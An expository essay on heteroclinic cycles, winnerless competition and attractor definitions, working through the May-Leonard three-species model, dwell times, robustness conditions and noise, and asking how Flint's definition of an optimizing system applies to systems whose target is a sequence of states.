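# Heteroclinic cycles, winnerless competition and chaotic itinerancy: when a system's target is a sequence of states

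## Attractors, saddles and the definition of an optimizing system

In heteroclinic cycles, winnerless competition and chaotic itinerancy, a system moves from one nearly steady state to the next and never settles in any of them. In a heteroclinic cycle, these states form a closed loop. Winnerless competition is the corresponding pattern among rivals, such as animal species or groups of nerve cells, in which the leader always gives way to another. Chaotic itinerancy is more irregular, because the system wanders among its ordered states through intervals of chaos.

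These topics belong to dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change under fixed rules. They also bear on the old question of when a system has a goal. On one common account, a system has a target if it ends up in the same small set of states from many starting points, even if it is disturbed on the way. A system that reliably runs through a series of states might seem to have a target too, but it does not settle in any of them.

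### States and equilibria

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states, called the state space, and a rule that determines how each state changes with time. Each state is a point in the state space, and the path the system follows through the space is a trajectory. A pendulum's state space has two dimensions, because its angle and velocity at one moment determine everything it does afterwards. When time is continuous, the rule is usually a differential equation; when time advances in steps, it is a map from each state to the next.

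A ball on hilly ground under a deep layer of syrup can illustrate different kinds of equilibrium. The syrup is so thick that the ball has almost no momentum. It creeps downhill, and its position on the map is its whole state. An equilibrium is a state that a system never leaves unless something disturbs it, so the ball is at an equilibrium wherever the ground is level: on a valley floor, on a summit, and at the top of a mountain pass. If nudged, the ball creeps back to the valley floor but leaves the summit for good. At the pass, the outcome depends on the direction of the nudge.

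An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if the system stays near it whenever it starts near enough. It is asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it. A valley floor has both properties. A point on a flat plain is only Lyapunov stable, because every point around it is also an equilibrium and a ball pushed an inch to the left stays there.

### Saddles

The mountain pass is a saddle, an equilibrium that the state approaches along some directions and leaves along others. A ball on the ridge above the pass creeps down the ridge towards it. A ball slightly off the ridge does nearly the same at first, then slides into one of the valleys.

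Eigenvalues measure how fast a state approaches or leaves an equilibrium. Close to an equilibrium, a smooth rule is almost linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian gives the velocity at each small displacement. A displacement along an eigenvector of this matrix grows or shrinks without turning, at a rate given by the eigenvalue. (If the eigenvalues are complex, the state spirals, and the real part is the rate.) When both eigenvalues of a two-dimensional system are negative, every small displacement decays to zero and the equilibrium is a stable node. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Calculation (saddle points and nodes)* defines a saddle as the case with one negative and one positive eigenvalue.

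The simplest saddle has just two equations, which *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (2014) uses to work out how long a system lingers:

x′ = λₛx,  y′ = λᵤy,  with λₛ < 0 < λᵤ.

The distance x shrinks exponentially at the rate λₛ while the distance y grows exponentially at the rate λᵤ. Suppose that λₛ is −2 per second and λᵤ is 1 per second, and let the system start at x = 1, y = 0.001. After two seconds x has fallen to about 0.018 and y is still only 0.007, so the system is very close to the saddle and barely moving. It then takes until nearly the seventh second for y to reach 1. In general, if y starts at a small distance δ and the system counts as gone once y reaches κ, the time it needs is

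T = (1/λᵤ) ln(κ/δ).

This is the dwell time, and it grows logarithmically as δ shrinks. With the rates above, each time the start is moved ten times closer to the ridge line, the stay lengthens by 2.3 seconds. A system can therefore look settled near a saddle for a long time, although only a trajectory with y exactly zero converges to it.

The states that do converge to a saddle form its stable manifold. In the landscape this is the ridge line, which separates one valley from the other. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes saddles as gateways between regions of state space, with a saddle's stable manifold often forming the boundary between them. In higher dimensions a saddle can have several unstable directions, and the number of them is its index.

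A path that leaves one saddle and arrives at another is a heteroclinic connection, and a closed chain of these connections is a heteroclinic cycle. The hilly landscape can contain a connection from a high pass to a lower one, but it cannot contain a cycle, because the ball only loses height and cannot return to the first pass. Informal talk about goals often pictures a ball rolling downhill, and that picture cannot describe any system that runs through a closed sequence.

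### Two definitions of an attractor

An attractor is, loosely, a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points, and its basin of attraction is the set of those starting points. Mathematicians have not agreed on a single exact definition, which matters to anyone who wants to use attractors to define a system's target.

Under the strict definition, an attractor must be asymptotically stable. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Strange attractor* defines an attractor as a compact invariant set (closed, bounded, and such that a system starting inside it stays inside) for which trajectories that start nearby stay nearby, and all trajectories from some neighbourhood converge to the set. The valley floor meets this definition, but the pass does not, because some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to it move away.

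In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) argued that the strict definition and its relatives exclude too much. One of his examples is the map that replaces x by x² − c, with c about 1.4012. Almost every starting point in a suitable interval converges to one set, yet the map has no attractor under most of the older definitions, because exceptional starting points that go elsewhere are scattered through every part of the interval. Milnor complained that this leaves no convenient way to describe where most points go.

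His own definition drops stability and counts starting points instead. A closed set A is an attractor if it meets two conditions:

1. The set of starting points from which the system converges to A has positive measure. Measure is length, area or volume, so there is some positive chance that a randomly chosen start leads to A.
2. No smaller closed part of A attracts the same starting points, up to a set of measure zero. Every part of A is therefore needed.

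The choice of measure hardly matters, since the definition only distinguishes zero from more than zero. A saddle fails even this weaker test because the states it attracts form a ridge line, which has no area. A ball dropped at random on the map has no chance of landing exactly on that line.

Two examples from Milnor show that an attractor under the weaker definition need not be stable. In both, the state is an angle θ on a circle. In the first, each step adds 1 − cos θ to the angle. This amount is positive except at θ = 0, where it is zero, so the state moves forward and approaches 0 from behind. The point 0 is the only attractor, but it is unstable because a state that starts just past it travels around the entire circle before returning. In the second example, each step adds sin²θ, which is zero at both 0 and π. Both points are attractors, and states just past one converge to the other.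 If something nudged the system slightly forward every time it had nearly come to rest, it would cycle between 0 and π indefinitely.

Such cases can occur without anyone tuning the equations by hand, as Kaneko (2003) found in *Prevalence of Milnor Attractors and Chaotic Itinerancy in 'High'-dimensional Dynamical Systems*. He simulated a set of identical chaotic units, each of which is influenced by the average of all the others. To measure how firmly each attractor holds the system, he let the system reach the attractor, gave it a random kick of size σ, and checked whether it came back. Repeating this gives a return probability, and the strength of the attractor is the largest σ for which that probability is still 1. In one run with ten units, two of the attractors had strengths of about 0.01 and 0.0012. Two others had a strength of zero, meaning that even arbitrarily small kicks could dislodge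 the system. Yet those two drew in 42% and 29% of the randomly chosen starting states, so most starting states led to attractors that did not reliably hold the system. (Kaneko reserves the name "Milnor attractor" for these fragile attractors, whereas Milnor's definition also covers stable ones.)

*Attractor* (Milnor, 2006) describes a still more permissive notion, convergence in the statistical sense, which requires only that the system's average distance from a set, taken over all the time so far, tends to zero. The system may keep moving away from the set, provided the share of time it spends away tends to zero. Milnor mentions a simple map of an interval, due to Hofbauer and Keller, for which almost every trajectory converges in this sense to a single point that repels everything near it.

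Under any of these definitions, attractors can take several forms. A fixed point is a single state at which the system comes to rest. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the system follows repeatedly, and nearby trajectories approach it if it is stable. A chaotic attractor is a set in which the system moves forever without repeating itself, and where small differences between starting states grow quickly.

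### Flint's optimizing system

In *The ground of optimization*, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint (2020) used these ideas to define optimization. Flint wanted a definition that covers both a computer program solving an equation and a group of people building a house, without first separating what optimizes from what it works on. Flint defined an optimizing system as a whole physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and that continues to do so despite perturbations along the way.

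The essay's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts from a guess and repeatedly moves the guess in the direction that reduces the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next step begins to correct it, and the final answer is the same. Most software crashes or gives a wrong result if a variable is changed at random. The house recovers from interference as the square root program does. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

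A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system. The basin is the valley, the target set is the bottom (or the several low points, if the floor is uneven), and the ball still gets there after a push. Flint accepts this as a weak case. A system that also includes a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom can cope with far more disturbances, such as a barrier across the slope.

Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system. They too come to rest, but if someone moves one ball a few inches while they are bouncing around, they come to rest in a different arrangement. The system has no target set that it reaches despite such changes, unless "every ball at rest somewhere" counts as one. A bottle cap does not qualify either. It keeps the water in the bottle, but the states it maintains are the same states it starts from, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

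Robustness, one of Flint's measures for comparing optimizing systems, is the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system without changing where it is heading, and the size of the disturbance it can take. Kaneko's strength measures that size numerically, and his results show that an attractor with a wide basin need not be strong. Flint calls a system robust if its basin is "deep and wide", but in Kaneko's simulation the attractors with the widest basins had no depth.

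Retargetability is whether a microscopic change to the system can give it a different target that it then pursues just as robustly. Change a few memory cells in a robot that carries a vase to one spot and it will carry the vase to another. No microscopic change to a ball in a valley makes it roll somewhere else. A tree, which grows towards its full size even after losing branches, lies in between, since to give it leaves of another shape one would have to alter the genes in all of its cells at once. (A third measure, duality, concerns how far one can tell apart the part that does the optimizing and the part it acts on. For the tree one cannot.)

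Like Flint, Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, treats a goal as a kind of attractor, but he counts only attractors far from equilibrium, which a system can maintain only with a continuing supply of energy. This restriction is meant to exclude the ball in the bowl, which does not look goal-directed to most people. Flint includes the ball, at the bottom of a continuous scale. The choice makes little difference for sequences of states, since both accounts still require us to identify the attractor.

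### Targets that move, and the satellite

Flint's definition does not require the system to come to rest once it has reached the target set. In a remark on dynamical systems theory, the essay describes a limit cycle as a system that "stably loops through a sequence of states", all of which belong to the target set, so the target is the whole loop. This seems right to me, and people who model real systems already think this way. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 survey, treats an attractor as a possible mode of functioning. In its ecological example, predator and prey numbers oscillate in the desirable mode, and the alternatives involve extinction.

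Flint illustrates the remark with a satellite in orbit, but this contradicts an earlier part of the same essay, which uses the satellite as an example of a system that does *not* optimize. A small change in its velocity moves it into a different orbit, and it has no tendency to return to the old one.

The earlier verdict is correct. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Limit cycle* defines a limit cycle as an isolated closed trajectory, meaning that no other closed trajectory lies right beside it. An ideal satellite is a frictionless mechanical system, and the University of Waterloo's *Limit cycles and separatrix cycles* notes that such systems can have families of periodic solutions packed together. The satellite's orbit is not isolated, because it has other closed orbits on either side, just as each resting point on the flat plain has other resting points beside it.

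Milnor's paper supplies a more general reason. The laws of frictionless mechanics preserve volume in state space: a cloud of possible states may change its shape but never shrinks. When a rule preserves volume, Milnor notes, every attractor coincides with its own realm of attraction, up to a set of measure zero. It draws in nothing from outside. This is Flint's objection to the bottle cap in another form, since the target set cannot be smaller than the basin if nothing ever contracts. (A real satellite in a low orbit does feel some drag, and so it does tend towards something, namely the ground.)

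Compare the system that Milnor uses to illustrate an attracting loop. In terms of the distance r from a centre and an angle, its equations are

r′ = r(1 − r²),  angle′ = 2.

If r is below 1 it grows, and if r is above 1 it shrinks, so from every starting point except the exact centre the state spirals onto the circle of radius 1 and goes round it at a constant speed. Close to the circle, an error in r decays exponentially at the rate −2. An error in the angle never decays, so a system pushed forward along the loop stays ahead of schedule forever. Even a stable limit cycle therefore corrects perturbations off the loop but not along it, and the target is the loop itself rather than a particular position on it at a particular time. A satellite would behave in the same way if it had thrusters and a controller that corrected its drift, and Flint's later remark would then be true.

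*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of a target that is a family of states. It studies patterns in Lenia, a simulated grid whose cells all update by the same local rule. Some patterns glide across the grid while keeping their shape. The paper treats each of these as an attractor consisting of the same shape at every position and heading, so the pattern stays at its target as it moves. The researchers blocked information from a three-by-three patch of cells on a pattern's body. This destroyed the pattern for some patch locations, but for others the pattern recovered its shape and moved off in a new direction. Flint's tree similarly still reaches full size after losing a branch, though in a different form. The satellite has no comparable feature that recovers after a disturbance.

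Limit cycles and gliding patterns thus fit the definition if the target set can have more than one member. It is less clear what the target is for a system that moves from saddle to saddle. Such a system spends nearly all its time near a few states, much as an optimizing system spends its time at its target, and someone who watched it briefly would take one of those states for the target. Flint also allows a version of the definition with a time limit, in which a system optimizes if it tends towards its target set up to some time T. If T falls during the stay at the first saddle, that saddle looks like the target, and if T falls during the next stay, the second one does. But the system leaves every saddle it reaches, and none of them is an attractor under the strict definition or under Milnor's. One could put all the saddles and the paths between them into the target set, as Flint does with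 the loop, but a set has no order, and the order in which the system visits the saddles may be the most reliable thing about it.

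## How an attracting heteroclinic cycle works

The standard example of a system that moves endlessly from saddle to saddle is the model of three competing species in May and Leonard's *Nonlinear aspects of competition between three species* (1975). None of its three saddles is an attractor, but for suitable parameter values the whole loop that joins them is one, even under the strict definition.

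### Three species and three saddles

Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the abundances of the three species, in units such that a species living alone levels off at 1. The model is

dAᵢ/dt = Aᵢ(1 − Aᵢ − αAᵢ₊₁ − βAᵢ₊₂),  with 0 < α < 1 < β,

where the index runs in a circle, so that species 4 means species 1 again. The bracket is the growth rate per head. It equals 1 in an empty habitat and falls as the habitat fills. Since α is below 1 and β above it, each species suffers less from one rival than from its own kind, and more from the other rival. Species 1, for instance, suffers mildly from species 2 and badly from species 3.

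The state space is the octant where no abundance is negative, and on each of its three faces one species is missing. A species that starts at zero stays at zero because of the factor Aᵢ in front of the bracket. Each face is therefore invariant, which means that a state that starts in the face never leaves it.

The model has three equilibria in which only one species survives, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). At the first, species 1 fills the habitat. If a few individuals of the other two are introduced, species 2 dies out because its growth rate, 1 − β, is negative, while species 3 multiplies because its growth rate, 1 − α, is positive. Species 1 returns to its level of 1 at the rate −1. The equilibrium is therefore a saddle with one unstable direction, an expanding rate e = 1 − α and a contracting rate c = β − 1. The three species follow equations of the same form, so the other two equilibria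 have the same rates. Species 3 displaces 1, species 2 displaces 3, and species 1 displaces 2, so the system visits the equilibria in the order 1 → 3 → 2 → 1.

Each invasion ends in a complete takeover. If species 1 and 3 are the only ones present, species 3 wins from any starting numbers, a case that Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *On the stabilizing effect of predators and competitors on ecological communities*, class as dominance. The connection from (1,0,0) to (0,0,1) thus lies in the face where species 2 is missing. The other two connections lie in the other two faces, and together they close the heteroclinic cycle. (Many papers, among them *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026), give the letters α and β the opposite roles, which reverses the order of visits and changes nothing else.)

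Only a state slightly off the cycle, with all three species present, can go all the way round it. A state on the first connection approaches (0,0,1) and goes no further, because species 2, which would have to invade next, is absent.

### Following one passage

Whether such a state gets closer to the cycle or further away depends on how the two rates compare. One passage is enough to see it. Suppose the state has just come from (0,1,0) to the neighbourhood of (1,0,0). Species 2 is in decline, and species 3 is rare because it lost ground while species 2 led. Start the clock when species 2 has fallen to some small level h, and let x be the abundance of species 3 at that moment. Near the saddle both change exponentially:

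A₃ = x exp(et),  A₂ = h exp(−ct).

The stay ends when species 3 reaches the level h, so the dwell-time formula for a saddle gives

T = (1/e) ln(h/x).

By then species 2 has shrunk to

x′ = h exp(−cT) = h(x/h)^(c/e).

The state now crosses to (0,0,1), where species 2 is the one that can grow. Its abundance x′ therefore plays the part that x played before, and the next dwell time is

T′ = (1/e) ln(h/x′) = (c/e)T = ρT,  where ρ = (β − 1)/(1 − α).

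The crossing multiplies x′ by a constant, which adds a fixed amount to T′. This amount matters less as the stays lengthen, and Gaunersdorfer (1991) proved in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors* that the ratio of successive stays tends to ρ.

Each species declines at the rate c during one stay and recovers at the rate e during the next. If it declines twice as fast as it recovers, its recovery takes twice as long as its decline, which gives the species that most recently lost the lead twice as long to decline.

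When ρ is above 1, each stay is longer than the one before, the rare species start each stay at a lower level, and the state approaches the cycle. When ρ is below 1, the reverse happens and the cycle repels. The condition ρ > 1 means β − 1 > 1 − α, or α + β > 2.

If the three species have different coefficients, the rates differ from saddle to saddle. The cycle then attracts if the product of the three contracting rates exceeds the product of the three expanding rates. Some stays may be shorter than the ones before them, provided that each full round takes longer than the last. The review *Heteroclinic networks for brain dynamics* (2023) gives a condition that is easier to check, namely that the contracting rate exceeds the expanding rate at every saddle. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

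In a loop of four species, one that has lost the lead declines during the next two stays, first at the rate c and then at another rate s. If the four saddles are alike, the cycle attracts when c + s exceeds e. Gaunersdorfer derived this condition, and *A new mechanism for stability loss from a heteroclinic cycle* (Postlethwaite, 2010) gives it in an equivalent form. The cycle can therefore attract even when c is smaller than e, if the species keeps declining during the second stay.

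In some cycles, the ratio c/e is not defined at every saddle. In *Robust heteroclinic cycles in pluridimensions*, Castro and Rucklidge (2024) study cycles that pass through mixed communities. Suppose species 1 gives way to a mixture of species 1 and 2, which species 3 then replaces. Neither species 1 nor species 2 is dying out as the state arrives at the mixture, so this saddle has no contracting rate. Castro and Rucklidge prove that if every saddle has a single exit, each cycle of this type contains at least one saddle with no contracting rate and at least one with two or more. To find out whether such a cycle attracts, one has to follow a state all the way around it.

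### A worked example

Take α = 0.6 and β = 1.8. Then e = 0.4, c = 0.8 and ρ = 2, so each stay lasts twice as long as the previous one. Let h be 0.1, and let the first stay last 10 time units. The table leaves out the short crossings between saddles.

| Leading species | Dwell time | Next leader's abundance at the start of the stay | Previous leader's abundance at the end of the stay |
|---|---|---|---|
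| 1 | 10 | 0.0018 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 20 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1 | 80 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁹ |

The last column gives the lowest level that the scarcest species reaches, and each entry reappears in the next row as the starting level of the next invader. Each doubling of the dwell time roughly squares these numbers, making them much smaller.

No real population can follow the model this far. If an abundance of 1 stood for a billion animals, the scarcest species would have fallen to about eleven animals at the end of the second stay and a millionth of an animal at the end of the third. Barendregt and Thomas (2021), in *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*, quote May and Leonard's own remark that "Biologically, the behavior (produced by the model) is nonsense", since a species whose numbers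 drop below one animal is extinct.

Computer simulations have a similar problem. The smallest positive number in ordinary double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and in this example the abundance of the scarcest species falls below that during the eighth stay. The program then rounds the abundance to zero, and the simulated system gets stuck at the ninth saddle. Gaunersdorfer notes that finite populations and numerical simulations both end up at a saddle in this way, and that it is impossible to predict which one.

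Simulations can also make a cycle look attracting when it is not. Postlethwaite describes a cycle of four saddles, two of which have an extra direction of escape. For some parameter values the cycle still attracts nearly all the states close to it, although it is not stable in the strict sense. For others, whole regions of nearby states approach the cycle for a long time and then move away. The cycle would look attracting if the simulation ended before they left, and even someone who saw them leave might blame rounding errors.

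### Which starting states reach the cycle

The model has one equilibrium at which all three species survive, each with the abundance 1/(1 + α + β). In the example this is about 0.29. Linearising there gives one eigenvalue of −1, for changes that affect all species equally, and a complex pair with the real part

((α + β)/2 − 1)/(1 + α + β).

The real part changes sign at α + β = 2, the same value at which the cycle changes from repelling to attracting. Coexistence is stable below that value, and small imbalances grow into oscillations above it, as *Stability of oscillations in the spatially extended May-Leonard model* (2025) also notes. With α = 0.6 and β = 1.8, a state close to the coexistence point circles it about once every 21 time units, and the oscillation's amplitude doubles roughly every 12 time units.

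If the three species start with exactly equal numbers, they stay equal and approach coexistence. Every other start with all three species present leads to the cycle. To see why, consider the quantity

V = A₁A₂A₃/(A₁ + A₂ + A₃)³,

which is largest, at 1/27, when the species are equally abundant and is zero when one of them is missing. The equations of the model give

d(ln V)/dt = −(α + β − 2) · [(A₁ − A₂)² + (A₂ − A₃)² + (A₃ − A₁)²] / (2(A₁ + A₂ + A₃)).

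When α + β exceeds 2, V falls whenever the species are unequal. It can never return to 1/27, so it keeps falling towards zero. As it does, the state approaches the faces of the octant, where the cycle lies.

The basin of attraction is thus the interior of the octant without its diagonal. The diagonal has no volume, so almost every starting point in the octant leads to the cycle.

V is rather like the height of the ball in syrup, in that it can only decrease. Unlike the ball, the system can keep going round a loop, because V is zero everywhere on the loop.

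When α + β = 2, the right-hand side is zero and V stays constant. The total abundance settles at 1, and the state follows a closed orbit in the plane A₁ + A₂ + A₃ = 1. There is one orbit for each value of V, and the orbits lie side by side like the satellite's. May and Leonard's abstract refers to "periodic limit cycle solutions", but by the usual modern definition these orbits are not limit cycles, because they are not isolated.

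### The slowing, and averages that never settle

An attracting heteroclinic cycle can be confused with a limit cycle because both bring the state repeatedly round the same loop from many starting points. A system on a limit cycle repeats with the same timing every round. As the state approaches the heteroclinic cycle in May and Leonard's model, the size of the swings stays bounded but each round takes longer than the last, with what they call "ever increasing cycle time".

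A small error also has a different effect than on a limit cycle, where a system slightly ahead of schedule stays ahead by the same amount. If species 3 starts at 0.0015 instead of 0.0018 in a second copy of the worked example, the first stay lasts about 10.5 time units instead of 10, the second 21 instead of 20, and the third 42 instead of 40. By the end of the fourth stay, the second copy is 7.5 units late, and the lag keeps roughly doubling. Both copies visit the saddles in the same order, but if we know the starting state only to within a few per cent, we soon can't tell which species leads at a given time.

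The slowing also keeps long-run averages from settling. In the worked example, species 1 has led for 90 of the first 150 time units, or 60%. Species 3 then leads for 160 units, which cuts species 1's share to 29% and raises its own to 58%. Species 2 leads for the next 320 units, which brings its share to 57%. Each stay takes up about half of all the time so far, so it shifts the averages by a large amount however long the system has been running.

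Near a saddle the leader's abundance is almost 1 and the others are almost 0. The average abundances are therefore nearly the same as these shares. At the end of a stay, the latest leader, the one before it and the one before that have shares that approach

ρ²/(1 + ρ + ρ²),  ρ/(1 + ρ + ρ²)  and  1/(1 + ρ + ρ²).

For ρ = 2 these shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The three possible ways to assign them to the species are the corners of a triangle. During each stay the average moves in a straight line from one corner towards the saddle the system is near, and it reaches the next corner when the stay ends. Gaunersdorfer proved that the average spirals out to the edges of this triangle and goes round them forever. She says that E. C. Zeeman first observed this but did not publish it, and that Hofbauer and Sigmund first proved it for the May-Leonard model. As ρ approaches 1 the triangle shrinks to a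 point, and the average converges again.

Time averages usually converge in chaotic systems, and *Time averages for unpredictable orbits of deterministic systems* (1992) points out that they often do so smoothly even when the oscillations are very irregular. A system with an attracting heteroclinic cycle is much more orderly, but the fraction of time that species 1 leads does not converge to a long-run value.

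A trajectory has historic behaviour if its averages never converge. *On Takens' Last Problem* (2016) shows that, for a class of attracting cycles in three dimensions, every trajectory starting in the basin has historic behaviour, except those starting on the cycle itself. It also shows that trajectories spend almost all their time near the saddles, or near the repeating orbits that take the place of saddles in such cycles, and almost none on the connections.

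For the May-Leonard model, the definitions of an attractor from the previous section therefore give different sets. Under the strict definition and Milnor's, the attractor is the whole cycle, including the connections. Under the statistical definition, it is only the three saddles, because the share of time spent anywhere else tends to zero. This difference matters to anyone who wants to infer the system's target from its attractor, because the statistical attractor leaves out the connections and therefore the order in which the system visits the saddles.

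### Why the connections do not break

A heteroclinic cycle looks as if it should be very fragile. In three dimensions, the path leaving a saddle of the May-Leonard type is a curve, and the states that converge to the next saddle form a surface. The saddles are connected only if the curve lies exactly in the surface. A small change to the equations will normally move the curve off the surface, so the trajectory passes to one side of the next saddle instead of converging to it.

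Ashwin, Karabacak and Nowotny (2011), in *Criteria for robustness of heteroclinic cycles in neural microcircuits*, generalize the argument by counting dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, a connection can survive every small change to the equations only if the dimensions of the first saddle's unstable manifold (the states that lead away from it) and the second saddle's stable manifold add up to at least n + 1. But the two dimensions for any single saddle add up to exactly n. The total around a cycle of p saddles is therefore pn, while p robust connections would need at least p(n + 1). At least one connection must fail the condition, so no heteroclinic cycle between equilibria of this ordinary kind is robust against arbitrary small changes.

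The cycle of May and Leonard survives small changes that make sense for a population model because they leave the faces of the octant invariant, since a species that is absent cannot reappear by breeding. The point (0,0,1) is a saddle in the full system, but within the face where species 2 is missing it attracts from every direction, so trajectories can reach it without fine tuning. The connection therefore persists if α and β shift a little, if each species gets its own coefficients, or if a slightly different function replaces the bracket. Castro and Rucklidge describe this as the general way in which heteroclinic cycles become robust. Each connection lies in an invariant subspace of lower dimension, and within that subspace it runs from a saddle to a sink.

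Invariant subspaces also arise outside ecology. Podvigina, Castro and Labouriau (2019), in *Asymptotic stability of robust heteroclinic networks*, describe "extinction subspaces" in population models and name symmetry as another common source. Guckenheimer and Holmes studied a symmetric example in 1988, in which reversing the sign of any coordinate leaves the equations unchanged. A state in which that coordinate is zero is its own mirror image. If it moved to one side, symmetry would require it to move to the other side as well, which is impossible, so the coordinate stays at zero here too. Postlethwaite adds a third source, the wiring of networks made of identical units.

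If a change violates the rule that zero stays zero, even slightly, the cycle disappears. Barendregt and Thomas simulated three pools of nerve cells using a model related to the May-Leonard model, in which inactive cells also switch on spontaneously at a small constant rate. The dwell times grow without limit when this rate is zero, but at a rate of 0.00001 the model settles into a regular oscillation. The spontaneous switching keeps each pool's activity from falling arbitrarily close to zero, so the next pool to dominate always has a minimum level to grow from.

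An ecological equivalent would be a small, constant flow of immigrants. In the worked example, an input of 0.00001 per time unit to each species would limit each stay to roughly 20 time units, and an input ten times smaller would lengthen the stays by only about 6 time units. The system would still visit the states in the same order, but the stays would no longer keep getting longer. Random disturbances have less simple effects than a constant input.

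### Testing models of nerve cells

In models of neurons, a variable that starts at zero often doesn't stay there, so something else must protect the cycle when the model is changed. Ashwin and colleagues give a test for whether a cycle is protected. For each connection, the test uses the smallest subspace that contains the connection and remains invariant under all the permitted changes. Within this subspace, the dimension of the first saddle's unstable manifold plus the dimension of the second saddle's stable manifold must be at least the dimension of the subspace plus one.

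If any connection fails, the cycle is not robust. If all of them pass, it is robust, at worst after an arbitrarily small adjustment to the equations. (The test concerns only whether the cycle continues to exist. Whether it attracts is a separate matter, which depends on the eigenvalues.)

In the May-Leonard model, the subspace is a two-dimensional face. The path out of the saddle contributes 1 dimension and the sink contributes 2, giving exactly the 3 needed.

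Ashwin and colleagues then applied the test to a model of three neurons in a ring, each of which inhibits its two neighbours with different strengths. Earlier work had reported robust switching in this circuit. The model's six variables are the amount of chemical transmitter each neuron releases and the amount of it bound to the receiving cells. At each of the three saddles, two neurons have saturated their receivers and the third is silent. Simulations show an attracting cycle in which each stay near a saddle is longer than the last, and the cycle appears to survive changes to any of the parameters.

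The symmetry of the ring is not enough to preserve the cycle, because a typical change that treats the three identical neurons alike will destroy it. If the permitted changes have to respect only this symmetry, the smallest invariant subspace that contains a connection is the entire six-dimensional space. The unstable manifold has one dimension and the stable manifold has five, which makes 6, but the test requires 7.

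A detail of the equations protects it: a connection whose receivers are fully saturated stays saturated. If the permitted changes also respect this rule, each connecting trajectory lies in a five-dimensional subspace, and the sum is again 6, which is now enough. The rule has the same role as "zero stays zero", but at the upper end of the scale.

Adjusting the parameters in the simulations could not have revealed this dependence, because every version of the equations contains the saturation rule. To have an exact cycle, a real circuit would need synapses that saturate so completely that none can drift back on its own. Saturation this complete is an idealisation, and a circuit that only comes close to it would have at best an approximate cycle.

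With four neurons, the wiring alone can protect the cycle. Ashwin and colleagues simulated four identical neurons, each of which acts on all the others after a short delay. Two identical neurons that start in step and receive the same input stay in step, whatever their internal workings, so the states in which neurons 3 and 4 fire together form an invariant subspace. The model moves between two rhythms. In both, neurons 1 and 2 fire together, as do 3 and 4, but the lag between the pairs differs. During one transition, neurons 3 and 4 stay in step while the other pair falls out of step and then back into step. During the next transition, the pairs exchange roles. This protection depends on the neurons being identical, which real neurons are not.

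The saddles in this last model are repeating orbits instead of equilibria. The dimensions of such an orbit's stable and unstable manifolds add up to n + 1, so a cycle can in principle survive arbitrary changes without any invariant subspace. However, some paths can lead away from such a cycle. In a three-dimensional example that Ashwin and colleagues discuss, a single path leads from the first orbit to the second, while infinitely many others leave the first orbit and go elsewhere, so the cycle is robust but not asymptotically stable. They rule this out by requiring every path that leaves one orbit to reach the next. If the next orbit is also a sink within an invariant subspace that contains all these paths, the cycle is robust, though it may still fail to attract.

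One can build almost any itinerary this way if one is free to choose the wiring. *Heteroclinic networks in coupled cell systems* (Garrido da Silva and Soares, 2026) proves that networks of identical coupled cells can realise any diagram of equilibria and arrows in which no arrow returns to the equilibrium it came from, even if several cycles share a saddle. The realisation is robust to small changes that preserve the wiring and keep the cells identical. One of the paper's constructions needs 2n + 1 cells for n equilibria. Cells that stay synchronised provide the invariant subspaces, so no abundance or firing rate has to stay at zero.

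## What noise does, and how the next state is chosen

Every real system has some noise, and even a tiny amount stops the stays near the saddles from getting longer. The system then goes round the cycle at a roughly steady pace that depends on the strength of the noise. If a saddle has more than one exit, noise can also determine where the system goes next.

### How noise stops the slowing

In the May-Leonard model, each stay outlasts the previous one because the next invader starts from a lower level each time. Noise puts a floor under this level. Suppose random disturbances of typical size ε keep knocking the invader's abundance away from zero. Once the abundance would otherwise have dropped below ε, the disturbances determine where the invader starts, so ε replaces x in the dwell-time rule T = (1/e) ln(h/x). The mean stay becomes

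T ≈ (1/e) ln(1/ε) + constant.

The constant depends on h and the details of the noise, but not on ε. In *Random perturbations of heteroclinic attractors*, Stone and Holmes (1990) derived estimates of this kind for the mean time a noisy trajectory takes to complete a circuit, and illustrated them with simulations of several systems.

With e = 0.4, noise of size 10⁻⁶ gives a stay of about 35 time units before adding the constant, and noise of size 10⁻¹² gives about 69, so making the noise a million times weaker only doubles this figure. In the earlier worked example, where h was 0.1 and the stays lasted 10, 20, 40 and 80 time units, the constant is about −6. Noise of size 10⁻⁶ would hardly affect the first two stays, but it would shorten the third from 40 units to about 29, and all later stays would also last about 29 units.

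Stays still vary in length because the disturbances don't leave the invader at exactly the same level each time. If the noise is Gaussian and the equations near the saddle are linear, the standard deviation of a stay is about 1.1/e, or 2.8 time units here, whatever the value of ε. With less noise, stays are longer, so they vary less relative to their length. The random differences add up from stay to stay, so the timing remains unpredictable in the long run. But the long-run averages settle, and each of the three interchangeable species leads for a third of the time.

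Bakhtin (2010), in *Noisy heteroclinic networks*, proved that as the noise tends to zero, with time measured in units of ln(1/ε), the trajectory becomes a process that stays at one saddle and then jumps along a connection to the next. In these units each stay still lasts about 1/e, while the crossings between saddles, which take a fixed amount of unscaled time, shrink to zero.

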